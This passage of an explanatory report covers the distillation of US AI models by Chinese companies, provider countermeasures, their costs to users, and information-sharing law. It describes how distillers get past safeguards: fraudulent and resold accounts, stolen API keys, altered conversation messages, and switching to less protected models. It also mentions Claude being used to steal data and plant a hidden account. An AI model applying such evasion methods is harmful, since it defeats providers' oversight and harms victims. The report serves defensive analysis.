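| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok | Reasoning, writing and legal skills for R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot | Since at least mid-2025 | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok | Software engineering and maths; named models include Kimi K2 and K3 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude, GPT-5 | Software engineering and customer service |
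| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude, Gemini | Reasoning and software engineering for M2 |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude, GPT-5 and its successors | Coding and multi-step tasks for Step 4 |
| Z.AI (Zhipu) | By mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Reasoning |

SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), also a source for the Z.AI entry, adds that StepFun organised its access around pools of employee accounts.

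Five of the six companies also appear in Anthropic's reports; Anthropic has not publicly accused the sixth, StepFun. This overlap is not fully independent confirmation, because the agencies drew partly on what US companies had already disclosed. For example, they repeat Anthropic's finding about how quickly MiniMax switched to a new Claude model.

Some details in the advisory are wrong or at least confusing. The agencies say DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and neither US model came out until the second half of that year. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3, in which case their dates are wrong. Their list of models that Moonshot distilled includes both Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and "Nano Banana", which are two names for the same model. It also includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights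 OpenAI published for anyone to use. These mistakes don't cast much doubt on the main accusation, but they are a reason not to rely on any single entry in the lists.

The agencies' claim that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3 is harder to judge. Kratsios had made a similar accusation in June, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. Anthropic, which is best placed to know, says the customer requests that Moonshot forwarded went overwhelmingly to Opus. It acknowledges one distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos models, but doesn't make clear whether this was Moonshot's campaign or Zhipu's abandoned attempt to distill Fable.

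### Awareness, encouragement and direction

The agencies say the six companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that this is a hedged claim that the government knew, not an accusation that it directed the companies. SecureWorld adds that the agencies present no direct evidence of state direction or coordination. The agencies may have classified evidence, but outsiders can't assess it.

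Chinese officials almost certainly knew, at least in 2026, that Chinese companies were distilling American models. US Commerce Department officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators at talks in Chengdu in July, according to three people who spoke to Reuters, and US companies had been making public accusations for more than a year. Nobody has published evidence for the stronger claim that officials knew about particular campaigns, including the false accounts, while they were under way.

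There is better evidence that Beijing encourages distillation in general. Government documents reviewed by Reuters promote it as a way to make AI cheaper and easier to use in manufacturing. But AsiaOne reports that the documents contain no instruction to distil American models. A factory that distils a Chinese model such as Qwen into a smaller one for its inspection cameras would be following the same advice. CyberScoop describes Beijing as tacitly encouraging the companies' use of American models without directing it, which seems a fair reading of the public record.

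The forwarded requests are evidence against close government supervision, because a government directing the campaign would have had good reason to stop Moonshot from sending military surveillance data to a US company. Officials could still have approved the campaign without knowing how Moonshot carried it out, or Moonshot could have ignored their instructions. But the campaign looks more like a company cutting corners than a state intelligence operation.

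Anthropic found that DeepSeek used Claude to write "censorship-safe" answers about dissidents and party leaders. This doesn't show that the state directed the work either, because Chinese AI companies have to follow the country's censorship rules, so DeepSeek had a commercial reason to train its models to answer this way.

The state can also benefit from distillation it did not order. Just Security argues that capabilities taken from US models could reach the Chinese military through military-civil fusion, the policy of sharing technology between civilian companies and the armed forces. This is plausible because the PLA already buys systems built on DeepSeek's models. The military may also be distilling US models itself. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Chinese military reportedly uses American AI models to train its defense systems* relayed claims that the tools used included some from OpenAI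 and Anthropic. If true, this would be much stronger evidence of a state role than anything in the advisory, but it would not show that the state directed the six companies.

### China's response

Chinese officials have consistently rejected the accusations. The embassy in Washington called the April memo's claims "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. The foreign ministry called the September advisory's claims unfounded accusations and smears (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*).

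The commerce ministry gave a longer answer, published in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry called distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, including American ones. It accused the United States of double standards and of trying to preserve a monopoly, and promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington took action against Chinese AI companies on these grounds.

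The ministry is right that distillation is common. Lambert says that academics and small developers in the US have long trained models on the outputs of commercial ones, though the providers' terms often forbid it, and that no provider has taken action against them. The ministry also said in July that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent US developers building products on Chinese open models.

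But American developers don't need false identities to use a model whose weights a Chinese company has published. The ministry's September statement did not address the fraudulent accounts, stolen cards or forwarded customer requests, which are the strongest parts of the American case. It also did not respond specifically to the claim that the government knew.

Chinese officials were a little more flexible in private. According to a US official, at the Chengdu talks they defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft. They made no concrete commitments, and the offer was fairly safe because it is unclear whether distillation counts as theft even under US law.

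Artists, authors and news organisations are suing US AI companies for training on copyrighted work without permission. This weakens the argument that learning from someone else's output is wrong in itself, though it doesn't excuse fraud.

### How much of China's progress comes from distillation

US agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' AI development, and a US official told Reuters that it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with US models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, describing it as one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

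The agencies rely mainly on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which show that the companies considered the data worth having, but not how much it improved their models. The agencies also call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. The figure does leave out a lot, but DeepSeek said in its technical report that it covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research and experiments.

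In February, Lambert independently estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax together obtained about 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. By comparison, Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning data contained about 20 billion. He concluded that the two companies' data could meaningfully improve a model but probably wasn't a crucial factor in their abilities. He expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect.

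The September figures weaken that conclusion, especially for DeepSeek. On the same assumption, 190 million exchanges would contain roughly 2 to 5 trillion tokens. The useful amount would be far smaller, because so many exchanges repeated earlier text or cleaned existing data, but it could still be large.

Lambert also gives two reasons for caution that don't depend on the numbers. First, training on a teacher's answers takes skill, because adding them to a training set sometimes makes the student worse, and researchers don't fully understand why. Second, the best models also need large-scale reinforcement learning, which requires a company to generate attempts with its own model on its own chips. However, a student can sometimes surpass its teacher. Lambert notes that Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Opus, and thinks much of this lead came from good distillation from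 unfinished versions of Opus.

Distillation may matter more in China because Chinese companies have fewer chips for generating their own training data and may struggle to buy good data locally. One Chinese team told the newsletter Interconnected that it had tried domestic data vendors and found the quality poor.

Anthropic takes a stronger view than Lambert of how much distillation helps. It says its experiments produced significant improvements with fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies collected, and that the benefits can spread to subjects the exchanges barely covered, including biology and hacking. The experiments are relevant evidence, but Anthropic gave no details of them in its September report. Anthropic also has an interest in distillation being seen as effective. It supports chip export controls and argues that China's rapid progress doesn't show that they have failed, because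 much of that progress depends on American models.

Kratsios made a more modest claim in April, writing that distilled models don't match the full performance of the originals and that companies relying on such "fragile foundations" should have little confidence in the results, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). This is in tension with the claim that distillation is the main reason Chinese models have nearly caught up, but they could both be true if the copies do well on benchmarks and less well in ordinary use.

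### Testing a released model

Outsiders can look for signs of distillation in the finished model. The crudest test is to ask the model to identify itself. If a Chinese model answers that it is Claude, it was probably trained on some of Claude's output. But the internet contains a lot of AI-written text, so the developer may have collected that output without ever querying Claude.

A better test compares how models answer the same questions. The studies of resellers showed that software can often identify a model from its answers alone. A tester could use similar software to check whether a new version of Qwen resembles Claude more than the previous version did, and more than models from companies that nobody suspects of distillation do. Without those comparisons, a resemblance is weak evidence of distillation, because models trained on similar text tend to give similar answers.

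A provider could get stronger evidence of distillation by slightly favouring certain words in its answers to suspicious accounts, then checking for the same preference in models released later. A match would make innocent explanations much less likely. However, a distiller could weaken the signal by rewriting the answers or mixing them with other data.

Where the company has published the model's weights, anyone running these tests should download them and run the model independently. If Moonshot is forwarding requests to Claude, someone who tests Kimi through Moonshot's own service may be testing Claude.

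Even a convincing match wouldn't show how the company got the data. The company might have used fraudulent accounts, bought transcripts from a reseller or downloaded a public dataset. The match also wouldn't show how much the data helped. The best way to measure that is to train the same model twice, with and without the American outputs, and compare the two versions. Chinese companies may well have done this, but they have little reason to publish the results.

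The next year may provide a rougher test of how much distillation matters. Anthropic estimates that distillers now collect far less data from Claude than they used to. If Chinese models keep pace anyway, distillation probably matters less than US officials think. If they fall behind, the cause will be harder to identify, because the US government announced in November 2026 that it would also tighten China's access to advanced chips.

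## What providers do after detection and how well it works

A provider can act against the accounts it has caught, or change its product so that unauthorised users get less out of it. Bans alone rarely keep a determined organisation out for long. Product changes seem to have reduced distillation more than bans have, but the main evidence is Anthropic's own estimate. These changes also make the product somewhat worse for ordinary developers.

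### Blocking a request

The mildest response is to refuse one request and leave the account open. Anthropic does this when its classifiers detect an attempt to extract Claude's reasoning. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article by 许 on a Chinese financial news site, puts the classifiers' false-alarm rate below 0.1%. If that rate is per request, a developer whose coding agents send 10,000 harmless requests a day could still have up to ten blocked daily, on average.

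Accounts that keep trying get lower usage limits. Since 24 September 2026, Anthropic has also charged for requests blocked by any of its safeguards with a false-alarm rate below 0.1%. This makes repeated attempts more expensive for distillers who pay their own bills, but it won't deter those who use stolen API keys, because the keys' owners get the bill.

### Asking for identification

In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for identification. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, individuals need a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must also give their legal name, address and registration number, which could help Anthropic find out who owns them.

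袁 reports that after the checks began, sellers on Telegram offered accounts they said had already passed. The checks may still hurt large networks, because a reseller with 20,000 accounts might need thousands of willing stand-ins, while a person in China who wants one account needs only one.

### Banning accounts and networks

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, across all countries and types of violation. It has banned tens of thousands for distillation, some less than two hours after they started.

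Banning an account quickly greatly reduces how much it can collect. At Alibaba's peak rate of about 860 exchanges per account per day, an account banned after two hours would have collected about 70 exchanges, compared with 8,600 after ten days. Even a reseller that can easily replace its accounts would find it expensive to open a new one for every 70 exchanges.

Banning a whole network at once should do more damage, but only if the provider finds all of it. Alibaba still had its second pool of accounts after Anthropic banned the first. Anthropic doesn't give separate totals for the two pools, so it is unclear how much the ban reduced Alibaba's collection, if at all.

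### Watching a network before closing it

A provider that bans the first suspicious account it finds may alert the operator before finding the operator's other accounts. If the provider waits, it can see which other accounts share the same payment cards and servers, collect evidence about who runs them, and learn what the operator wants.

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, so Anthropic could follow the process from data collection to launch. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, which suggests that safeguards on a new model have to work from the first day. Anthropic doesn't say whether it deliberately left MiniMax's accounts open.

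Waiting can increase the harm. At the peak of Alibaba's activity, each extra day would have given Alibaba nearly 3 million more exchanges. Delay is even harder to justify when the user is breaking into other organisations' networks, because it harms victims who don't know that the provider is watching.

### Cloud partners and lawsuits

Anthropic needs cloud companies' help to act against customers who reach Claude through them. After reports that Chinese companies had used Microsoft's Azure to get around Anthropic's ban, Anthropic said it was expanding its detection systems and closing accounts worldwide, according to Free Press Journal. Partners with zero data retention are a harder problem, as the virologists' platform showed.

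A cloud company can also sue. In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that people were using its customers' API keys to generate illicit content with its Azure OpenAI service, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*. The people doing this had collected the keys from public websites. In December, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia.

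Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) reports that the court allowed Microsoft to seize a website central to the operation. When the court unsealed the filings in January 2025, members of the group began to blame one another, and some apparently emailed Microsoft's lawyers to accuse other members. Others posted the lawyers' personal information online.

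In February Microsoft named four defendants, who lived in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It accused the network of altering the AI services' capabilities and reselling access to people who made sexual images of celebrities and other harmful content. Microsoft was preparing to refer the case to law enforcement in the United States and other countries.

The lawsuit gave Microsoft a court order against the website and new information about the group, neither of which it could have got by cancelling keys. But Microsoft took about five months to file it, and the defendants were scattered around the world. Microsoft didn't accuse any of them of distillation or of working for the Chinese state. A case against a Chinese AI company would be harder to win because distillation is less clearly illegal than using stolen keys.

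### Protecting Claude's reasoning

Anthropic's main product changes protect Claude's reasoning, the material distillers want most. Claude now summarises its reasoning instead of showing it in full. Anthropic compared the two as training data, using reasoning from Opus 4.8. According to 许, a model trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, while one trained on the summaries scored 71.8%. The drop is substantial, but the summaries were clearly still usable for training. How much of the training benefit they removed depends on the model's score before training.

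A second change, described in Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, affects long conversations through the API. Anthropic sends the customer Claude's full reasoning in encrypted form, and the customer's software sends it back with each new request, along with the earlier messages. Distillers often alter those messages, so Anthropic now checks that they match the originals and rejects the request if they don't.

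The check applies to all API accounts on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies only to accounts opened since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic saw the most distillation-related abuse in new accounts. It also covers customers on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms.

Many legitimate developers also edit earlier messages, for example to shorten a long conversation or change the tools Claude can use. They have to adapt their software or let Claude continue without its earlier reasoning, which can significantly increase the number of tokens they pay for.

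On several recent models, only the account that produced a piece of encrypted reasoning, or a linked account, can use it. This should make bans more effective, because a distiller can't easily continue its saved conversations from a new account.

These defences probably explain much of the drop that Anthropic reported in October, when it said the amount of reasoning distillers extracted had fallen by 90% to 99% (Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks*, 2026). That figure doesn't show how much Claude-written code or other finished work they still collected.

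### Research on answers that are harder to learn from

A provider could also alter the answers themselves. Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, tested nine ways of doing this. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the teacher, answered 10,000 questions. Jiang applied each defence to the answers, trained a smaller Qwen model on the result, and measured how much the defence reduced the quality of the teacher's answers for ordinary users. These are five of the ten conditions:

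| Defence | Student's maths score | Student's coding score | Average loss of quality for users |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 0% |
| Heavy rewording | 69.4% | 90.2% | 7% |
| Wrong answers to 30% of questions | 66.6% | 93.9% | 10% |
| Answers cut off at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 5% |
| Working removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 31% |

Most of the defences hurt users more than they hurt the student model. When 30% of the answers were deliberately wrong, the teacher model's maths score fell by almost a quarter, but the student's score barely changed.

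Removing the working was the only defence that made a large difference, and only in maths. Even this result is doubtful, because the teacher model's own maths score fell from 78.4% to 12.6%, and deleting the working after a model has reached an answer shouldn't make the answer wrong. The software may have deleted many of the answers too, in which case the experiment exaggerates both the protection and the loss of accuracy.

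None of the defences did much to protect coding skills. Jiang suggests that finished code already contains the logic a student needs. Anthropic found that summaries reduced a student's coding score, but it used SWE-bench, which involves finding and fixing faults in large programs. The reasoning probably matters more there than in Jiang's coding problems, which each require writing a single function.

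Jiang tested only a simple distiller that used every answer as it arrived, and a more careful one would probably lose less. The teacher and student also came from the same family of models, which may have made copying easier.

Newer methods change the teacher's reasoning more subtly. Antidistillation sampling and DOGe, both from 2025, try to keep the reasoning readable while making it less useful for training other models. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) proposes another way to keep the reasoning useful to people. The method in *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) changes the style of answers only for users the provider considers illegitimate. Most customers therefore get normal answers, but a customer the provider wrongly suspects could get altered ones without knowing it.

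It is hard to say how well such methods would work against a real campaign. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues found in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) that the apparent effectiveness of antidistillation sampling depended on the attacker they assumed. They recommend specifying how many requests the attacker can send, how much data it has and how it can use the API, and warn that a company or regulator could otherwise get a false sense of security. *The Distillation Game* (2026) adds that hiding the explicit reasoning doesn't solve the problem, because other parts of a useful answer can also help a distiller.

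### Where blocked users go

Before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking skills. Fable's safeguards against cyber misuse interfered so much that Zhipu gave up on it, and its employees switched to Opus 4.6 and another US company's leading model, specifically because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

This is good evidence that a safeguard can change a distiller's plans, since Anthropic observed both the switch and the reason for it. It is also good evidence of displacement, because Zhipu moved part of the work to an older Anthropic model. A provider can therefore undermine its strongest safeguards by leaving its other capable models less protected.

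Anthropic has urged other developers and platforms to build similar defences, because distillers can otherwise move to the least protected model. But distillers are often paying customers, and a competitor that did nothing would keep the revenue from them, at least in the short term. According to 许, Anthropic said it had given up "meaningful" revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of distillation traffic.

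Bans can also push ordinary users towards resellers, known as transfer stations. 袁 describes a user in China who recovered a banned account by appealing but then said he only dared to use transfer stations. Users who switch this way have less privacy and a greater risk of getting the wrong model, and Anthropic learns less about who is using Claude.

### Costs to legitimate users

Nobody outside Anthropic knows how many of its bans are mistaken. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, equal to about 11% of appeals. In the previous six months, it received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans, or about 3%. The increase could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes, reviewed appeals more generously, or both.

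The reversals are a poor measure of wrongful bans. Many innocent users probably never appeal, and some successful appeals come from people who weren't eligible in the first place. An appeal template that circulated in China in 2024 had users claim to be Americans on a business trip, and at least one person who used it got an account back.

No AI Lockout, a campaign against account lockouts, objects that companies sometimes reconsider a lockout after a public complaint, while most users can only submit a form and get no reply. It wants every appeal to get a real review and an explanation. Detailed explanations would also help resellers avoid the next ban, but a provider could at least tell users which rule it thinks they broke. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, users banned for violating its usage policy can still export their data, which limits the damage somewhat.

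Identity checks require users to trust another company with sensitive documents. Persona, Anthropic's verification contractor, collects and holds the ID images and selfies, and Anthropic can view them when needed, such as to review an appeal. Anthropic says it doesn't train its models on this data or share it for marketing, but may have to disclose it in response to valid legal demands.

Checks that users don't know about are harder to defend because users can't object to them, even when the information used, such as a time zone, is not very private. The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported, in *從禁運芯片到封禁賬號* (2026), that Claude Code had secretly used the time zone and proxy settings on users' computers to judge whether they were connected to China. According to Sputnik, an Anthropic employee acknowledged the check, described it as an experimental anti-abuse measure that began in March, and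 promised to remove it.

People from unsupported countries who live elsewhere may face the greatest uncertainty. In October 2026, several users said Anthropic had banned them after they verified their identity with Russian documents, according to Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026). Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reports that one was a paying subscriber in New Zealand. The next month, some users described similar closures after showing Chinese passports, while others kept their access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access*.

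Anthropic has not confirmed that nationality was the reason for any of these bans. Its published rules concern location and ownership, so banning a Russian in New Zealand over their passport would go beyond them. The banned users may instead have created their accounts in an unsupported country, which is grounds for a ban. A student who signed up in Shanghai and later moved to Auckland could lose access this way.

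Enforcement inside China is also uneven. 袁 describes a user whose three accounts all still worked, even though his computer was set to Chinese and Shanghai time and his saved Claude profile listed his location as mainland China.

### The case for and against vetting users

Providers could avoid some of these problems by offering their most sensitive capabilities only to people and institutions they have vetted. Anthropic thinks this is the only safe way to offer advanced biology capabilities, because someone developing a medicine and someone developing a weapon can make the same request.

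One researcher used Claude to build an atlas of venom peptides and a system for designing new ones. The stated aim was to find painkillers and other medicines, but the work could also have helped someone design paralysing agents. Claude's biological classifier is meant to keep novices from making known weapons, so it mostly let the work proceed, as Anthropic intended. Anthropic eventually banned the account for evading its regional restrictions. A better classifier wouldn't necessarily have helped, because the text didn't show how anyone would use the results.

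Restricting access also seems to help against distillation. As of September 2026, Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, neither of which was available to the general public. Distillers usually need many accounts, and a provider that checks every customer can notice unusual traffic from a customer much sooner.

However, special programmes can attract fraud, as Anthropic's programmes for universities, security researchers and startups did. Anthropic has since tightened its checks on them. Outsiders can also get in through a vetted organisation's careless contractor, as the forum members who reached Mythos did.

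Vetting is likely to favour well-known institutions over independent researchers and small laboratories, even if the smaller groups' work is equally safe. It also gives a private company considerable power over who can do certain kinds of research. The provider may learn little about a particular project from an institution's name, so it still has to keep some data and look for misuse. Users with good reasons for wanting zero data retention, such as hospitals with patient records, might have to choose between privacy and the best model.

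For researchers in China, vetting would make little difference unless Anthropic also changed its regional policy. In a February 2025 interview, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company could offer Claude in China through the API for work such as drug development and energy, with restrictions on military and other high-risk uses. Seven months later, Anthropic extended its ban to Chinese-owned companies abroad.

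## How providers share findings with each other, the public and the government

After a provider bans an account, it can publish what it found, warn other companies, tell the victims or report to the government. Some laws require particular reports, but most sharing is voluntary, so the provider usually decides which cases to share, when, and in how much detail.

| Channel | What the provider sends | Who receives it |
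|---|---|---|
| Public threat report | Selected cases, sometimes with technical indicators | Anyone |
| Direct warning | Details that could identify the same user elsewhere | Another AI company or a cloud company |
| Frontier Model Forum | Vulnerabilities, threats and worrying model capabilities | The Forum's six members |
| Notice to a victim | Evidence of a break-in or a stolen key | The affected organisation |
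| Referral | Evidence of a crime or a national security threat | The FBI, CISA, the NSA or another authority |
| Testing agreement | Models to test and findings about their risks | The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
| Letter to Congress | A summary, often with policy proposals | A committee |

Public reports have the widest audience, but they cover only selected cases. Anthropic describes the cases in its September 2026 report as the most notable and novel it had found, not as typical misuse. The report therefore shows what people have managed to do with Claude without showing how often they do it.

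A public report can still help other companies recognise the same group. In July 2026, Microsoft described hackers who stole data and spread malware through hotel Wi-Fi. Two months later, Anthropic reported that a Russian espionage group had used Claude in operations that relied on the same method. It linked that group to one Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard.

Direct warnings can be more specific. For distillation, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, suggests sharing account details, network origins, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, so two companies that receive the same prompt can find the match by comparing codes, without showing each other the text. But with ordinary hashing, changing a single character produces a completely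 different code, so a distiller who varies the wording would avoid a match. Shared payment cards and servers are probably more useful, because replacing them costs more than rewording a prompt.

The government has tried to make voluntary reports more consistent. In January 2025 CISA published a playbook for sharing information about AI incidents. The FBI, the NSA, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI helped write it, according to CyberScoop's *CISA’s AI cyber collaboration playbook aims to spur information-sharing*.

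The agencies' standard request for reports is a better fit for the victim of a break-in than for an AI company. For example, *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools* (FBI, CISA, NSA and NCSC-UK, 2026) asks for the date, time and place of the incident, the type of activity, the number of people affected, the equipment used and a contact person. A provider with 5,000 suspicious accounts would have trouble fitting its best evidence, the links between the accounts, into that list.

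### The Frontier Model Forum

The Forum's six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Forum's executive director, Meserole (2026), in *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, all have joined a voluntary agreement to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and capabilities specific to the most advanced models. The agreement covers hacking as well as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Members share through a private channel, so outsiders can't see how much they send.

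The Next Web reported that by early April 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were using the Forum to alert one another to patterns of distillation. They don't seem to have gone much further. Just Security quotes Meserole as saying that antitrust concerns had made members cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and that they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it".

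The Forum's membership also excludes some relevant companies. SpaceXAI, which develops the Grok models, does not belong, and neither do any startups. According to the September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, DeepSeek and Moonshot distilled Grok models. A warning shared only through the Forum would therefore not reach one of the companies they targeted. The Forum covers cloud platforms better, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft are members. Routing services are not members, although they often know more than the provider about where a request came from.

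### How long disclosure takes

Anthropic detected GTG-1002, the hacking campaign it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days, it investigated the campaign, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and coordinated with authorities. It published its findings on 13 November, about two months after detection.

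Anthropic did not name the authorities or give the date of any notice. It also did not make clear whether it warned all of the roughly 30 targets or only the handful whose networks the group had entered.

The timing of warnings matters because the attacks moved quickly. In one theft, Claude worked for two to six hours to copy a database, sort the contents and create a hidden account to get back in. A warning a week later would have been too late to protect the data, but the victim could still have removed the hidden account. Even a much later warning would have been useful, since the group apparently passed its access on to other teams. An organisation that heard nothing before November had little information to act on, because Anthropic published no technical indicators.

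Providers have good reasons to delay publishing their findings. A report can show attackers what the provider knows, and victims may need time to secure their networks. These reasons apply much less to private warnings.

For distillation, the delays varied more. Alibaba's campaign ran from May to July 2026, and Anthropic published its account on 10 September, six to ten weeks after the campaign ended. Xiaomi's campaign ended in April, so the public learned about it almost five months later. Anthropic's publication schedule probably explains some of the difference. It released threat reports in March, August and November 2025, and the next one in that series came out ten months later. A case can go unpublished for months between reports unless Anthropic announces it separately, as it did with distillation in February 2026.

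The US government knew about some of Alibaba's activities before September, because OpenAI had told it in June about the Alibaba-affiliated users OpenAI had cut off. The Next Web reports that around April, Anthropic publicly accused Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign against Claude. If that date is right, the accusation concerned a campaign before the one that ran from May to July. The agencies' advisory came out two days before Anthropic's September report, but it dates Alibaba's distillation to late 2025. It is unclear when Anthropic told the government about the May to July campaign.

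Congress sometimes hears about a problem before the public gets a full account. OpenAI sent its letter about DeepSeek to the House committee on competition with China on 12 February 2026, the same day that Google published its threat report and 11 days before Anthropic's announcement. ASIS International reports that US companies also told the House Foreign Affairs Committee about distillation from China. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* says that in April that committee approved a bill that would require the government to assess such campaigns, publish a list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them. A letter to Congress can therefore help change the law, but it also lets a company choose the evidence that best supports its own policy proposals.

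A delay of a few months is long in this industry. Meserole testified that the US lead over foreign models had shrunk from 12-18 months to 4-6 months, partly because of distillation. On that estimate, the time between the end of Xiaomi's campaign and its disclosure was about as long as the US lead. Other providers may have received private warnings much earlier.

### What the government shares with companies

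In its April 2026 memo on distillation, NSTM-4, the White House promised to share information with US AI companies about distillation campaigns and their tactics. It also promised to help companies coordinate, work with them on best practices, and explore ways to hold distillers accountable. Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* notes that the memo is addressed to the heads of federal departments and agencies. A company that receives no information probably can't enforce the promise.

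In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) calls these steps reasonable but compares them to the ineffective measures the US used during two decades of Chinese intellectual property theft. He would put more emphasis on restricting chip exports. The Center for Data Innovation makes the narrower criticism that existing law gives the government no systematic way to share intelligence with the companies under attack.

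In July 2025, the administration proposed an AI information sharing and analysis centre, led by the Department of Homeland Security, where companies could exchange warnings with one another and the government (described by the Washington think tank FDD, 2026). Meserole advised Congress to strengthen existing channels instead of creating new ones, because building on relationships that already work would be faster. His approach would suit the Forum's members better than the companies outside it.

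The clearest public result of the promise in NSTM-4 is the September advisory, AA26-251A, which came out four and a half months after the memo. Anyone, including small AI companies outside the Forum, may read and share it. But Alibaba can read it too, so the agencies had to leave out anything that would reveal their sources or help a distiller avoid detection. They may have given some companies more detail in private.

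The agencies recommend that companies take three immediate actions: look for suspicious accounts and requests, subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, and compare activity across model providers, cloud platforms and the services that combine access to several models. These recommendations are not binding. The agencies call for information-sharing that includes the government and allied countries, but reporting to the government is not one of the three actions.

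The Next Web criticises the advice to alter answers, saying it harms innocent customers. Following the advice on sharing as well could make that harm worse. If Anthropic passed a mistaken suspicion to OpenAI, the customer might get altered answers from both companies and have no ban to appeal against.

### What privacy law allows

The main US law on voluntarily sharing customers' data is the Stored Communications Act of 1986. Congress wrote it for services such as email, and it is not obvious whether or how it applies to conversations with an AI model, so a cautious provider would assume it applies.

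The Act treats the contents of communications differently from other records, such as a customer's name, payment details and IP addresses. A provider covered by the Act may not voluntarily disclose contents to anyone unless an exception applies. It may give the other records to another company, but it needs an exception to volunteer them to a US government agency. Anthropic might therefore find it legally easier to send a suspicious IP address to OpenAI than to the FBI.

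Two exceptions are especially relevant:

- **Emergencies.** A provider may give contents or records to the government if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. An attack on a hospital's systems might qualify. Distillation almost certainly would not.
- **Protecting the provider.** A provider may disclose what is necessary to protect its own rights or property. This fits distillation and stolen access reasonably well. It fits less well when a paying customer uses Claude to monitor dissidents, since the main victims are other people.

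A provider might also rely on a customer's consent, for example through the provider's privacy policy, but a court might not accept a general clause as consent to a particular disclosure. The Act matters less for a report that describes a group's methods without revealing its conversations, which is roughly what Anthropic publishes.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives stronger protection to companies that share cyber threat indicators, such as the address of a server that attackers use. Companies can share these indicators even when other laws would prohibit it. The act also protects them from certain lawsuits if they follow its rules, which include removing personal information that they know is not directly related to the threat.

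Congress let that law lapse at the end of September 2025, days after Anthropic's ten-day investigation of GTG-1002. It revived the law in November and, in early 2026, extended it again to 30 September 2026. Information shared after that date is protected only if Congress extends the law further.

Even when it is in force, the 2015 law fits hacking much better than distillation. Its definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes conduct that only violates a consumer service's terms. That exclusion may not apply to API customers, who usually agree to commercial terms, and some campaigns that use stolen keys may fall under the law. But a distiller with a paid account can copy a lot without breaking into anything.

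### What antitrust law allows

Antitrust law limits agreements between competitors. The risk seems low if Anthropic tells Google that an IP address belongs to a reseller. But a court might treat an agreement between the two companies to refuse the same customers as a boycott, and an agreement to delay new models as an illegal limit on output. FDD adds that cooperation against distillation could involve sharing large amounts of user data or information that affects prices.

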